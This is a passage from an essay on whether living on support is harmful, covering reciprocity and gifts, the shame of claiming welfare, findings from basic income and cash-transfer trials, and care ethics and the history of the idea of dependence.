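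Mauss thought Europeans still felt something similar. They returned invitations, tried to outdo each other in buying rounds of drinks, and felt wounded by charity. In the societies he studied, giving was often a contest for rank, so someone who only received would keep losing. In a foreword to Mauss's essay, the anthropologist Mary Douglas recalled working for a charitable foundation, where new staff soon learned that recipients do not like the giver. She blamed donors for wanting nothing back, since this leaves the recipient outside any mutual relationship. But many of the essay's examples involve public giving, and a private monthly payment may not have the same effect.

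In 1960 the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner proposed that nearly every society has a *norm of reciprocity*, which requires at least that people help those who have helped them and do not injure them. For a gift of the same value, the debt is larger if the recipient badly needed the help, if the donor could hardly afford it, if the donor seemed to want nothing for himself, and if nobody made him give. By this standard a Grantley resident owes her foundation more than a Lawton resident owes the state for the same income, because the trustees choose to pay and Lawton's officials have to.

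The norm of reciprocity usually exempts the very young, the sick and the old, according to the encyclopedia entry *Reciprocity, Norm of*. Healthy adults may not want the exemption, since it puts them in the same position as children.

Psychologists have tested whether people mind help that they cannot repay. In a 1971 experiment, Greenberg and Shapiro gave participants work that was hard to finish without help. Those who expected to be able to return the help later were more willing to ask for it than those who did not. Kenneth Gergen and colleagues (1975) had students in Japan, Sweden and the United States play a betting game. When a player had almost run out of chips, he received some that supposedly came from another player, with a note telling him either to keep them, to return the same number later, or to return them with interest. On the whole, players most liked donors who asked for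 the same number back.

A few chips in a game are very different from years of rent and food. Even so, self-interest cannot easily explain why players preferred a loan to a gift.

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant advised people to accept no favours they could do without. He also advised donors to present their help as a trifle or as something owed, because a favour humbles the recipient by reminding him that his welfare depends on someone else's generosity. Experiments with cash aid suggest that such wording can affect how recipients see themselves, but Grantley's trustees could still stop paying the income even if they called it "what we owe you".

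Sometimes donors owe what they give. Kant thought that rich people can afford to be generous mostly because unjust governments have favoured some people over others, and he asked whether their help then deserves to be called beneficence. He also denied that a lord who looks after his serf like a father is a benefactor, since the lord has taken away the serf's freedom. The Lakota were in a similar position when officials handed them rations owed as part of the payment for the Black Hills.

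Loriaux, in *Kant and Global Distributive Justice*, identifies two weaknesses in Kant's account. A poor person cannot enforce a duty of beneficence, and when someone does fulfil it, this creates an inequality of status. Allais (2014), in *What Properly Belongs to Me*, finds a remedy in Kant's political philosophy. She describes a man who begs in a clown hat, sometimes on his knees, at a road junction near her home in South Africa. Someone collecting for a charity, she points out, could wear the same costume without degrading himself. On her reading of Kant, begging is humiliating because the person has to ask strangers to choose to meet his basic needs, and it would still be humiliating if it reliably brought in enough money.

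Allais compares this with a country where all the land is private. People could cross it only with the owners' permission, even if the owners gave it readily, so the state has to build public roads. For the same reason, she argues, the state must relieve absolute poverty unconditionally. In practice, most public relief has conditions, and applicants who no longer have to ask strangers for money must convince an official that they qualify.

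### What a claimant has to admit

The American philosopher John Rawls called self-respect perhaps the most important of the goods that everyone needs, whatever their aims. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) divides it into a person's conviction that her plans are worth carrying out and her confidence that she can carry them out, as far as this is up to her. A government cannot give people self-respect, but it can provide what Rawls called its social bases, which include equal rights and institutions that publicly treat everyone as an equal citizen. He later added that the worst-off should not be objects of pity, and that people who lack any opportunity for meaningful work may lose their self-respect.

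In 1998 the British philosopher Jonathan Wolff argued that a welfare system can damage self-respect by trying to be fair. He was criticising *luck egalitarianism*, the view that society should compensate people for bad luck but not for bad choices. An extract from one of his lectures (Wolff 1999, in *Podium*) illustrates the view with Aesop's grasshopper, who sang all summer and asks the ants for food in winter. The ants owe her nothing if she chose to sing, but they owe her something if she was unable to work, which she would have to prove.

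If jobs are plentiful and a man still cannot find one, he must admit to himself, and then convince an official, that he has done his best and nobody wants to employ him before he can qualify for support. Wolff called this a *shameful revelation*. He also complained that constant demands for proof make claimants feel distrusted, and that officials often treat them rudely. Training might make officials politer, but claimants would still have to make the same admission. Wolff therefore favoured unconditional benefits, although some would go to people who had chosen not to work.

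Firth (2013), in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?*, replies that people are ashamed of lacking something only if they believe their worth depends on it. In an ideal egalitarian society, nobody would think less of a person for having few marketable talents, so admitting this would not be shameful. This may be right about an ideal society, but many claimants live among people who do judge them by their jobs. A benefits office can stop asking humiliating questions much sooner than it can change how people judge claimants.

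Anderson, in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), objected to what such aid expresses, whether or not anyone feels ashamed. She imagined a State Equality Board that sends a letter with each cheque, telling people that they are getting extra money because they have few marketable talents. Firth quotes her charge that luck egalitarianism expresses "contemptuous pity". In Anderson's account, a compassionate person notices that someone is suffering, while a pitying person also judges the sufferer inferior to himself.

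Anderson would instead have the state guarantee everyone what they need to live as equal citizens, without ranking their talents. She still expected most people who could work to do so in return, and she counted caring for dependants as work. Her proposal removes the insulting letter but leaves open what standing people would have if there were no work for them to do.

### Poverty, claiming and receiving

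A person on benefits may be ashamed of being poor, of what she has to do to claim, or of receiving support at all.

| Cause of shame | Example | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | A boy stays away from a party because he cannot bring a present | More money, whatever its source |
| Claiming | A woman has to explain to an official why nobody will hire her | Fewer tests and questions |
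| Receiving | A man with a comfortable allowance hides where it comes from | A change in what people think receiving it means |

For *Poverty in Global Perspective* (2013), a study of the shame of poverty, Robert Walker and colleagues interviewed adults and children living in poverty in Britain, China, India, Norway, Pakistan, South Korea and Uganda. They defined poverty by local standards, so a poor Norwegian had far more than a poor Ugandan, but people described the experience in very similar ways. In every country they spoke of shame. Some pretended to be better off or avoided other people, and some had thought of suicide.

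The interviewees also felt that other people shamed them, including officials who ran anti-poverty programmes. Interviews like these cannot show how common the shame was. But people felt it even in rural Uganda, where the state gave few poor families any money, so receiving benefits cannot be its only cause.

Ben Baumberg used a representative survey of people in Britain in 2012 to try to separate the kinds of shame. Relatively few respondents thought that claiming benefits was shameful in itself. More thought that other people looked down on claimants, or that the process of claiming was degrading. A claimant can therefore see nothing shameful in claiming and still dread her neighbours' opinion or her next benefits interview.

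Economists have estimated how much people dislike claiming welfare by studying those who go without money they could claim. Robert Moffitt (1983) studied American women who headed families and did not take the welfare they qualified for. He concluded that they disliked being on welfare, and that a larger payment did not increase this dislike. But some of the women may not have claimed because they did not know they qualified or found the forms too difficult.

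Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo (2019) tested whether ignorance and paperwork were keeping people from claiming food benefits. They studied about 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified but were not enrolled. They left one group alone, wrote to a second to say that they probably qualified, and wrote to a third with the same information and an offer of help with the application. Over nine months, 6 per cent of the first group enrolled, compared with 11 per cent of the second and 18 per cent of the third. Ignorance and paperwork had therefore kept some people away. But more than four in five of those offered help did not enroll, and shame may have been one of their reasons.

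Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli (2015) tried to reduce the shame directly. They worked with the US tax authority, which wrote to 35,050 people who had ignored an earlier notice about a tax credit for low earners, leaving $26 million unclaimed. Simpler letters, and letters that displayed the amount more prominently, led more people to claim. Letters meant to reduce stigma, for instance by presenting the credit as a reward for hard work, did not increase claims. But the credit is only for people with earnings and comes as a tax refund, so there may have been little stigma to remove.

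A laboratory experiment by Friedrichsen, König and Schmacker (2018) comes closer to testing Wolff's argument. Participants could take a payment that left them better off, but in some sessions others would learn that they had taken it. They were more reluctant to take it when eligibility depended on doing badly on a test rather than on luck, which supports Wolff. They were also more reluctant when other participants had to pay for it. This suggests that abolishing eligibility tests would not remove all the shame, because people also dislike appearing to live at others' expense.

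### Recipients who are not ashamed

Yet pensioners, pupils at public schools and heirs all live partly on what other people provide, and few are ashamed of it. Many do not think of it as support. In a 2008 survey, the political scientist Suzanne Mettler asked Americans whether they had ever used a government social programme, and also asked about particular programmes. Among people who had received Social Security pensions or survivors' benefits, 44 per cent said they had never used a government programme, compared with 25 per cent of people who had received food stamps.

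Three features might explain the difference: everyone gets the benefit, the recipient has contributed to it, or the recipient owns it.

| | Does everyone get it? | Has the recipient contributed? | Does the recipient own it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State pension | Nearly everyone who reaches old age | Usually | No |
| Public schooling | Nearly every child can | No | No |
| Inheritance | No | Usually not | Yes |
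| Food benefits | No | Often, through taxes | No |

The three benefits that rarely cause shame have no feature in common, so there may be more than one way to avoid shame.

**Universality** removes the need for a shameful revelation. Classmates may learn a great deal about a child's parents if she gets a free lunch reserved for poor children, but they learn nothing about them from her place at a public school. Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2022) compared Americans' survey answers with official records and found that people were less likely to conceal their benefits where more of their neighbours received them too. Thomas Paine had anticipated the point in *Agrarian Justice* (1797), where he proposed paying £15 to everyone at the age of 21, including the rich, "to prevent invidious distinctions".

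Grantley's residents likewise have no reason to feel inferior to their neighbours, but they may feel inferior to the trustees, who do not live on the foundation's income. Nearly everyone on some Lakota reservations received rations, and officials still looked down on them for living on a dole. Supporting everyone may therefore do little to prevent shame when they all depend on a few outsiders, such as the owners of the AI systems that support them. People can also feel indebted to a benefactor who supports their whole town.

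People who have contributed towards a benefit do not incur a debt by receiving it. Mauss defended social insurance by arguing that wages do not fully repay a worker who has given his life and labour to his employers and the community, and that both still owe him some security against unemployment, sickness and old age. President Franklin Roosevelt similarly thought that payroll taxes would give Americans a moral and political right to their pensions.

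A pension can feel earned even when it is worth far more than the recipient's contributions, partly because people agree that it is earned. Ida May Fuller, a legal secretary from Vermont, received the first monthly Social Security cheque in 1940. She had paid $24.75 in payroll taxes and collected $22,888.92 before she died at the age of 100.

Other people's expectations may matter as much as what a recipient has paid. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that Germans who went from long-term unemployment into retirement became considerably more satisfied with their lives, although they had no job before or after. People who retired from a job showed no such improvement. Nobody expects a pensioner to look for work, so the formerly unemployed no longer fell short of others' expectations. They also no longer had to deal with an employment office, which may account for some of the improvement.

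In a place where nobody had a job, people might stop expecting one another to work, and this source of shame would fade. It would be harder for people to keep feeling that they had contributed. Those who had worked before the jobs disappeared could say they had earned their support, but their grandchildren could not, unless everyone agreed to count something else as a contribution, such as raising children or looking after the old.

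**Ownership** can spare people shame even when they did not work for what they have and most others get nothing like it. An heir has usually done nothing for her money, but she does not have to ask anyone for it. It would be different if her father had left the money in a discretionary trust, because she would have to ask the trustees for each payment and perhaps explain what she wanted it for, as a Grantley resident might. Some of heirs' ease may come from wealth, since they tend to be rich and people rarely look down on the rich. But a poor woman who inherits her mother's cottage is not usually ashamed of it either.

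Paine based a universal claim on ownership. He argued that the earth had originally belonged to everyone, so landowners owed the rest of the population compensation as a right, not as charity. People could make a similar claim to things that many generations helped to create. Mauss observed that societies like to regard inventions as products of the collective mind as much as of an individual one, and want them to become public property quickly.

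Residents who had received Grantley's endowment as a gift might still feel indebted for it, but their children would inherit it, and heirs seldom feel they owe anything to whoever first gave the property to their family. A claim based on past work, by contrast, grows weaker with each generation that has not worked.

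## What cash programmes show about effort, agency and stigma

People who had never worked might be harmed by living on support even if they felt no shame about it. In the 1980s two American political scientists argued that long-term support weakens effort and responsibility. Charles Murray wrote in *Losing Ground* (1984) that welfare gave poor people good short-term reasons to avoid low-paid jobs and marriage, although this left them worse off in the long run. Lawrence Mead blamed the terms of welfare more than the money. In *Beyond Entitlement* (1986), he argued that the government harmed recipients by expecting nothing of them, and that it should require them to work.

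Neither Murray nor Mead was complaining about a benefactor's power. By their reasoning, support could harm people as easily in Lawton, where the law guarantees it, as in Grantley. Mead's remedy would also give officials more power over recipients. Murray accepted some forms of cash support. In 2006 he proposed replacing existing benefits with $10,000 a year for every American adult, partly because he thought people with a known income would have to take more responsibility for their lives.

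The charge has outlasted the welfare system that Murray and Mead attacked. According to Dolan (2026), in *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments*, governments that debate a guaranteed income still have to answer whether parents would stop working. If the charge is right, trials of cash programmes should find that recipients

1. work less and put the time to no better use,
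2. aspire to less than they did before,
3. do worse after the payments end than if they had never received them.

A fall in working hours does not by itself show that cash has damaged a recipient's character. A surgeon who wins the lottery may also cut her hours, and few people would draw that conclusion about her.

### Hours of work

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Work, compared with people who were not paid or received very little |
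|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020–23 | 1,000 people on low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | 1 to 2 hours a week less |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 people living alone | €1,200 a month for three years | No significant change |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for two years | About six days more in a year |
| Kenya, from 2018 | Every adult in 44 villages | About $22.50 a month for 12 years | No change in total, but more self-employment |

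Of these trials, the American one gives the charge the most support. OpenResearch, a non-profit part-funded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, studied 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, whose households had an average income of about $29,900. A randomly chosen third got $1,000 a month and the rest got $50. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that people who got $1,000 worked about 1.4 hours a week less than those who got $50, or nearly two working weeks a year. Their partners cut back by a similar amount. The share of recipients with a job fell by 3.9 percentage points, and for every dollar a household received, it earned about 29 cents less.

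The recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, looking for work or self-improvement. Recipients who were out of work stayed out for 0.8 months longer on average, but neither their pay nor their working conditions improved when they found a job. These results do not match the hope of basic income's supporters that it would let people hold out for better jobs.

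Murray and Mead could fairly say that their first prediction came true here, though on a moderate scale. Household income rose by about 40 per cent and hours worked fell by about 5 per cent. People will disagree about whether leisure is a worse use of time than work. A warehouse worker with two small children may have good reason to prefer an extra hour's rest to an extra hour's pay.

*Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that recipients in Germany neither left their jobs nor significantly reduced their hours. They worked about 40 hours a week, as did the 1,580 people in the comparison group, according to FRIBIS, a basic income research institute in Freiburg. They also changed jobs and took training courses more often. WU Vienna, the university where one of the researchers works, notes that both the public and academic experts had expected a much larger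 fall in work. But only 122 people received the payments, so the trial could have missed a reduction as small as the American one.

The Finnish trial comes closest to testing Mead's argument. The social insurance agency, Kela, replaced the basic unemployment benefit of 2,000 people with a payment of about the same amount, which they received without having to look for work and kept if they found a job. In the first year they worked about as much as other unemployed people. In the year to October 2018 they worked 78 days on average, about six more than the others. The government had meanwhile tightened the rules for ordinary claimants, so we cannot credit the basic income with the whole difference. Still, on Mead's view, people excused from their obligations should have worked less, and they did not.

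### The 1970s experiments, re-examined

Some of the newest evidence comes from the oldest trials, which the American and Canadian governments ran between 1968 and 1980. They tested a *negative income tax*, which guarantees a family a minimum income and withdraws part of the payment as the family earns more. Economists came to believe that the experiments had reduced work only slightly, except in Seattle and Denver. The payments there also appeared to break up marriages, which reduced support for the policy in Congress. Murray used the findings on work and marriage in *Losing Ground*.

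The economists Chris Riddell and Craig Riddell have reanalysed all five experiments. In Winnipeg they found undigitised paper records that enlarged the Canadian sample by 65 per cent, to 821 couples. Their reanalysis found, as Dolan reports, that married people had reduced their working hours far more than economists believed. But the payments had not increased divorce, and the Canadian couples became happier and more satisfied with their marriages. An earlier version of their paper traces the original divorce finding entirely to Seattle, where the paid and unpaid families had differed from the start, and reports that the Canadian couples did more work at home and socialised more. Murray was therefore closer to right about work than his critics had thought, but wrong about marriage.

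Families on a negative income tax had reason to work less because they needed wages less and kept less of what they earned. But in a separate paper on single parents, Riddell and Riddell found that those already on welfare worked more after joining the Denver and Manitoba experiments, probably because ordinary welfare had taken away even more of their earnings. This response shows that these parents had not lost the capacity for effort while on welfare.

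### Support that people expect to last

Murray and Mead worried mainly about long-term support, but most trials last two or three years. The Kenyan trial is an exception. It covers 14,474 households in 295 villages, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*. GiveDirectly, the charity that pays the money, divided the villages into four groups. It promised every adult in the first group a monthly payment for 12 years, and every adult in the second the same payment for two years. Households in the third got a lump sum worth as much as the two years of payments, and the fourth group got nothing.

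*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared the villages after nearly two years, when all three paid groups had received about the same amount. The first two groups had been treated identically until then and differed only in how long they expected payments to continue. If the prospect of support weakens effort, people expecting ten more years of payments should have made the least effort.

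Villages promised 12 years of payments had 25 per cent more non-farm businesses than unpaid villages, and those businesses' net revenues were almost twice as high. People worked fewer hours for farmers and more for themselves, so their total hours did not change. Gains were smaller in villages promised only two years of payments, though the difference could be due to chance. Lump sums did at least as well as the 12-year promise, so people also invested when they received the money at once and expected no more. Two of the researchers are directors of GiveDirectly, but they had registered the main outcomes in advance, which made it harder to report only the favourable ones.

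Similar results are common in poorer countries. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) combined 115 studies of 72 programmes and found that cash increased work, income and psychological wellbeing on average. The 2026 version concludes that there is no evidence that cash generally discourages people from earning. One likely reason is that a Kenyan who cannot borrow money to stock a shop can use the cash to open one. Few of OpenResearch's recipients started a business, so this effect may not carry over to rich countries.

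Cash can also change whom people depend on. In a pilot in three Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon, recipients relied less on insecure wage work elsewhere and spent more time on their own farms, according to *Newsletter 33, November, 2026* (UBI piloters network, 2026). Counting only their hours of wage work would have made them look idle when they had become more independent. The pilot is weaker evidence than the Kenyan trial because the evaluators surveyed only 82 people, who had received training as well as money.

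### Ambition, wellbeing and control

None of the trials found that recipients became less ambitious. OpenResearch's recipients became more interested in running a business and more willing to take financial risks, but they were not significantly more likely to start a business. They were also more likely to move house. Recipients in their twenties may have spent longer in education, but the difference was too small to be sure of.

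Less encouragingly, recipients became more likely during the trial to say that a health problem or disability limited the work they could do. The share was 28 per cent in the control group and about 4 points higher among recipients. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that some had used the money to see a doctor and get a diagnosis, while others may have wanted an explanation for not working. The difference was no longer significant by the last survey.

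The findings on wellbeing are mixed. In Germany, life satisfaction rose by 0.417 standard deviations and stayed higher for three years, according to an interview published by UBIE, a European campaign for basic income. A gain of that size would lift an average person above about two-thirds of the comparison group. Mental health also improved, and recipients felt they had more control over their lives. In Finland, recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for other unemployed people, and were more confident that they could influence things. But fewer than a third of the Finns surveyed responded, and contented people may have been more likely to do so. Kenyan recipients were less depressed.

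American recipients were happier than the control group in the first year, but no happier in the second or third. This may partly be explained by how people used the money. The Germans saved about 37 per cent of it, while the Americans spent nearly all of theirs and finished the trial with little or no more savings and possibly more debt. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that cash improves mental health if it enables people to take charge of their lives and change them, which is harder for someone who has spent the payment by the end of the month.

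### After the payments end

If support had made people less able to look after themselves, the damage should be easiest to see after the payments ended. OpenResearch's recipients began taking more steps to find work in the final year. After the last payment, they were still somewhat less likely than the control group to have a job, but the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant. A longer follow-up could show whether it closed completely.

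The longest-running evidence is on one-off grants. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) describes a Ugandan programme, run by others, that gave groups of young people about $375 each. For four years they earned more than similar people without a grant, but by the ninth year the others had caught up. In the twelfth year, during the pandemic, men who had received a grant were earning 22 per cent more than those who had not. GiveDirectly has an obvious interest in good news about cash, but it also reports the years when the benefit disappeared, and recipients did not fall behind in any of them.

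But a single grant cannot get anyone used to regular support. We know much less about people who relied on a monthly payment for ten or twenty years and then lost it.

### The same cash, described differently

Receiving support can also affect how people see themselves, and a benefactor's choice of words may make this better or worse. Stanford News' *'Poverty alleviation' and 'needy?'* (2020) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Catherine Thomas and her colleagues offered cash worth two days' wages to 565 people in poor neighbourhoods of Nairobi. Everyone was offered the same amount, but each person heard one of three descriptions of it, chosen at random:

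- a way to reduce poverty and meet the basic needs of the poor,
- a way to pursue personal goals and become financially independent,
- a way to support the community and help it grow.

The participants then answered questions about themselves and chose from six videos, two on business skills and four for entertainment. Those who had heard the community message felt less stigma about receiving the money than those who had heard the poverty message, and were more likely to choose a business video. The message about personal goals made people more confident in their abilities but did not significantly change how much stigma they felt or which videos they chose.

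The Nairobi result calls for caution. The payment was small, and the researchers asked their questions soon after delivering the message, when people may have been repeating what they had just heard. Thomas, Premand and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *How culturally wise psychological interventions can help reduce poverty* that the two encouraging messages did not differ significantly from each other, and they call the result suggestive.

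Their own, larger experiment supports it indirectly. It involved 2,628 women in a cash and business programme in rural Niger. Some took part in an extra activity about getting ahead together and keeping good relations with others, and some in one about personal initiative. A year later, the first group was doing better economically than women who had neither activity, while the second felt more capable but was no better off. The experiment does not test descriptions alone, because the researchers added an activity instead of only rewording an offer.

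A programme's rules may affect stigma more than its staff's manners do. *A dignity framework for respectful development* reports on a Kenyan experiment in which small acts of respect by an aid organisation did not improve recipients' wellbeing or their belief in themselves. The sociologist David Calnitsky read old survey answers from Dauphin, a small Canadian town where every family could join a 1970s cash experiment, and found that people who disdained welfare often accepted these payments without embarrassment. They did not think of the scheme as welfare, and their neighbours could join it too.

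Charities have little financial reason to call people needy. When Thomas and her colleagues showed the three messages to 1,400 potential donors, the wording made no difference to how much they were willing to give.

### Why the trials say little about power

Even on effort, the trials cannot show what would happen if support were permanent and covered everything. Someone who knows that her payments will stop in three years has a good reason to keep her job. Most trials also pay scattered individuals whose friends and neighbours still go to work, but Murray thought that welfare changed what whole communities respected. Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner estimated that participation in work fell by 11.3 percentage points in Dauphin, and that nearly 30 per cent of this fall came from people influencing one another, an effect that a trial paying one family per street would not have measured.

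The programme is limited as evidence about a benefactor's power because the organisers had given most of it up. OpenResearch told recipients when the payments would end, reminded them repeatedly as the date approached, and kept paying them even if they refused to answer the researchers' questions. Few benefactors would use less discretion, and nobody wanted votes, silence or gratitude in return. Most recipients could also have kept working or found work if the money had stopped, unlike people whose labour nobody would buy.

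The trials do offer some evidence about workers' power over employers. Pettit and Lovett expect a basic income to let people refuse bad jobs, which should force employers to improve them. OpenResearch found no improvement in pay or conditions. But its 1,000 recipients were scattered across Dallas, Chicago and the surrounding counties, so an employer who lost one could hire somebody else on the same terms. In the Kenyan villages, where every adult received cash, fewer people wanted to work for farmers, and wages rose. Being able to refuse a job may help each worker more when other workers can refuse too.

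Researchers could test the other claims about power by paying two groups the same amount, guaranteeing the payments to one group and telling the other that the payer might stop at any time. They could then compare how freely each group criticised the payer. None of these trials did this, and many people would think such a test cruel.

Ontario's government unintentionally created something like the second condition. In 2017 it began paying about 4,000 people on low incomes in a planned three-year trial. The Conservatives said before the 2018 election that they would let the trial finish, then cancelled it within weeks of taking office. Some recipients had enrolled in college or rented better homes because they trusted the promise. They asked a court to overturn the cancellation, and in 2019 it refused.

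## Whether dependence itself is harmful

When Ontario ended its trial early, recipients had to fall back on wages, relatives or ordinary welfare. Most people would call only those on welfare dependent, although the others also relied on somebody for their living. Nancy Fraser and Linda Gordon's *A Genealogy of Dependency* (1994) traces how the word acquired this narrow meaning. Some philosophers argue that dependence is a normal part of every human life. If they are right, Grantley's residents may have a complaint about the trustees' power, but not about depending on someone.

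### How wages came to count as independence

"Depend" originally meant "hang from". Fraser and Gordon distinguish four later meanings of dependence. A person may rely on someone else for her living, lack a legal identity of her own, as married women once did, or live under an outside power, as a colony's inhabitants do. The fourth meaning is a character trait, such as weak will or neediness, and people hardly ever used the word this way before the industrial era.

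In the late sixteenth century a dependent was a servant or retainer. By the eighteenth century a gentleman might have "an independency", a fortune large enough to live on without working. Anyone who worked for someone else, whether a serf or a wage labourer, was dependent. Most people were, so dependence was no disgrace, although it meant lower rank and usually no political rights. Begging for public help was already shameful, but England's Poor Law of 1601 treated wandering paupers as too independent and was meant to return them to their home parishes.

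White working men later changed what independence meant. Radicals had called wage labour "wage slavery", but political rights belonged to independent men, so workers who wanted the vote had to show that a man could be independent while earning wages. They paid less attention to whether he owned his tools or controlled his work, and more to what he earned and how he spent it. He counted as independent if he earned a "family wage", enough to support their children and a wife who had no job. Few men earned that much, and most families also relied on the work of women and children. The new meaning also made the employer's power harder to see. By this standard a well-paid craftsman at Pullman was independent, even though one company could take away both his job and his house.

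The definition excluded paupers, who lived on poor relief, and housewives, who worked without pay. It also excluded enslaved and colonised people, however much the economy relied on their work. Earlier writers had described colonised peoples as dependent as a result of conquest. Nineteenth-century imperialists claimed instead that these peoples were dependent by nature, and that this justified conquering them.

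In the 1890s American reformers began to say "dependent" instead of "pauper", hoping to avoid insulting poor people, but the new word became an insult too. According to Fraser and Gordon, the officials who ran Social Security in its early years made pensions look respectable partly by stigmatising assistance for the poor, and they pressed states to keep that assistance low. Few Americans now call pensioners dependent. One mother on assistance thought a job must be easier because "when you work, you don't have to report to anyone", although most employees report to a supervisor. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association made dependent personality disorder an official diagnosis, with symptoms that match the faults people had once found in housewives, paupers and slaves.

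This history gives us good reason to distrust the word, but it does not prove that dependence is harmless. A sixteenth-century servant suffered no disgrace for being a dependent, but her master could still beat her. Fraser and Gordon want to draw attention back to power of this kind. They quote Edward Sparer, a lawyer for the American welfare rights movement, who thought that whether living on a welfare cheque was good or bad depended on whether a better source of income was available. He thought the real problem was that recipients depended on "the whim of the caseworker".

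### Everyone needs care

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote in 1973 that dependency was normal in a child and abnormal in an adult. The philosopher Eva Kittay disagrees, partly because of her daughter Sesha, who cannot speak, read or walk without help. *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (Kittay 2011) describes Sesha at 40 as a sparkling woman who loves music, food and company, and who will always need other people for almost everything. Everyone is similarly dependent as a baby, and many people are again when ill or old. Kittay calls this *inevitable dependency*. She works in care ethics, which starts from people's need for one another's care rather than from agreements between independent equals.

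Care also makes the carer dependent. Kittay (1997), in *Women, Welfare, and a Public Ethic of Care*, argues that a mother who looks after a small child all day cannot also earn a living, so she needs support from a husband, a relative or the state. The cause is her child's need and the way society organises work, not a fault in her character. The result is a set of *nested dependencies*, in which the child needs the mother, the mother needs the father's wages, the father needs an employer, and the employer needs customers. Politicians who call such a family self-sufficient overlook its dependence on the employer and the customers.

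Carers are also less free to leave than most people. A waitress who walks out on a bad boss abandons only the job, but a mother who wants to leave a bad marriage has to think about what will happen to a child she loves and has a duty to look after. Goodin argued that the state should protect dependent people from exploitation, and Kittay adds that their carers need the same protection.

Kittay's model is the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. She calls the wider principle *doulia*. Since we all needed care to survive, we should make sure other people can get it too, including those who do the caring. She would pay everyone who looks after a dependent person, much as unemployment insurance covers workers in general. A parent could use the money to stay at home or to pay for a nursery. The state would provide the money, but the carer would answer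 mainly to the person she cared for. Officials could step in if she neglected or abused that person, but could not otherwise tell her how to live.

*Dependent Rational Animals* (MacIntyre, 1999) goes further than Kittay does, arguing that we depend on other people even for our ability to think for ourselves. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* explains, children follow whatever desires they have until adults teach them to ask what is good for them, and adults still need friends who will question their excuses. In what MacIntyre calls networks of giving and receiving, people help whoever needs it, without necessarily expecting anything back. Such networks need people who can reason independently and who also have the *virtues of acknowledged dependence*. Bernacchio (2018) includes among these *just generosity* and *misericordia*, or compassion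 for people in distress. MacIntyre criticises Aristotle for admiring people who think themselves too superior to need anyone.

The American legal theorist Martha Fineman extends the argument to people who need no care at the moment. In *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008) she argued that everyone is vulnerable all the time, since illness, accidents and economic crises can happen to anybody. How well people can cope depends largely on what they have received from families, schools, employers and other institutions. She concluded that the state should make sure these institutions do not protect only some people.

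On this view, the wrong lies in neglecting or despising dependent people, or in leaving their carers to bear the burden. A critic of Grantley might answer that the residents are still at the mercy of its trustees, even though the trustees have done none of this. Care ethics can accommodate that complaint. MacIntyre warns that relationships of giving and receiving usually reflect hierarchies of power, which can serve as "instruments of domination and deprivation". Kittay's account of carers is largely about how hard it is for them to leave.

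Care also limits how far rules can replace discretion. Fixed rules may be enough to pay a pension, but nobody could look after Sesha by fixed rules alone, because her carer has to notice what she wants today. Kittay also mentions the comedian Richard Pryor, who said that multiple sclerosis had taught him to trust people for the first time, since he could no longer cross a room without help. Whoever held his arm could have let him fall. If good care requires some discretion, people can protect themselves from its abuse only by having someone supervise the carer or by being able to switch to another carer.

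### Choosing one's own help

Disabled people in the independent living movement, which began in the United States around 1970, wanted that choice. Judy Heumann, one of its founders, wrote that independence meant "being able to make independent decisions", not doing things physically alone. By this definition, a woman who cannot dress herself is independent if she decides who helps her, when they come and what she wears. Kittay also quotes Michael Oliver, who argued that economic, political and social forces, rather than physical limitations, made disabled people dependent.

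Direct payments put Heumann's definition into practice. Before 1997, British councils could arrange help for a disabled person but could not lawfully give her the money to arrange it herself. Now a council can assess her needs and pay her the cost of meeting them, so she can employ a personal assistant. If he is rude or always late, she can replace him, whereas a council service might send whoever was on duty. She still needs as much help as before, but no single helper can ask for much in return because she can hire someone else.

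A disabled person who employs her own assistants with council money still depends on the council to decide how much she gets. In 1988 the British government set up the Independent Living Fund, which gave severely disabled people money to employ assistants. In 2012 it announced that the fund would close. Five recipients persuaded the Court of Appeal in 2013 that the minister had not properly considered the effect on disabled people, but the government made the same decision again and closed the fund in 2015. Councils took over the recipients' support, and some people lost hours of help. The recipients had been able to choose their assistants, but they had no control over the fund.

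Kittay has other doubts about independence as an ideal. Sesha cannot choose or dismiss an assistant, so somebody has to do it for her. An assistant who only carries out another person's decisions may also become a mere instrument. These are good reasons to pay assistants properly and to appoint people who will speak up for Sesha, but not to stop people who can choose their own assistants from doing so. *Four Paradigm Cases of Dependency in Care Relations* contrasts Kittay with the philosopher Anita Silvers, who thought that helping relationships tend, by their structure, to marginalise the person being helped. Pryor's experience suggests that they need not, but he was rich enough to choose his helpers.

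### Differences between dependents

Kittay sometimes describes people's dependence on one another only as "interdependence". Cockburn thinks the word describes a modern economy accurately but hides the choices people face within it. He cites the political theorist Carole Pateman, who pointed out that many women had to choose between depending on a husband and depending on a welfare state, because they could not be independent. A woman deciding whether to leave her husband needs to know what he could do to her and what a welfare office could do, and hearing that everyone is interdependent does not help her. Grantley's trustees and residents are also interdependent, because the foundation needs residents to feature in its annual report.

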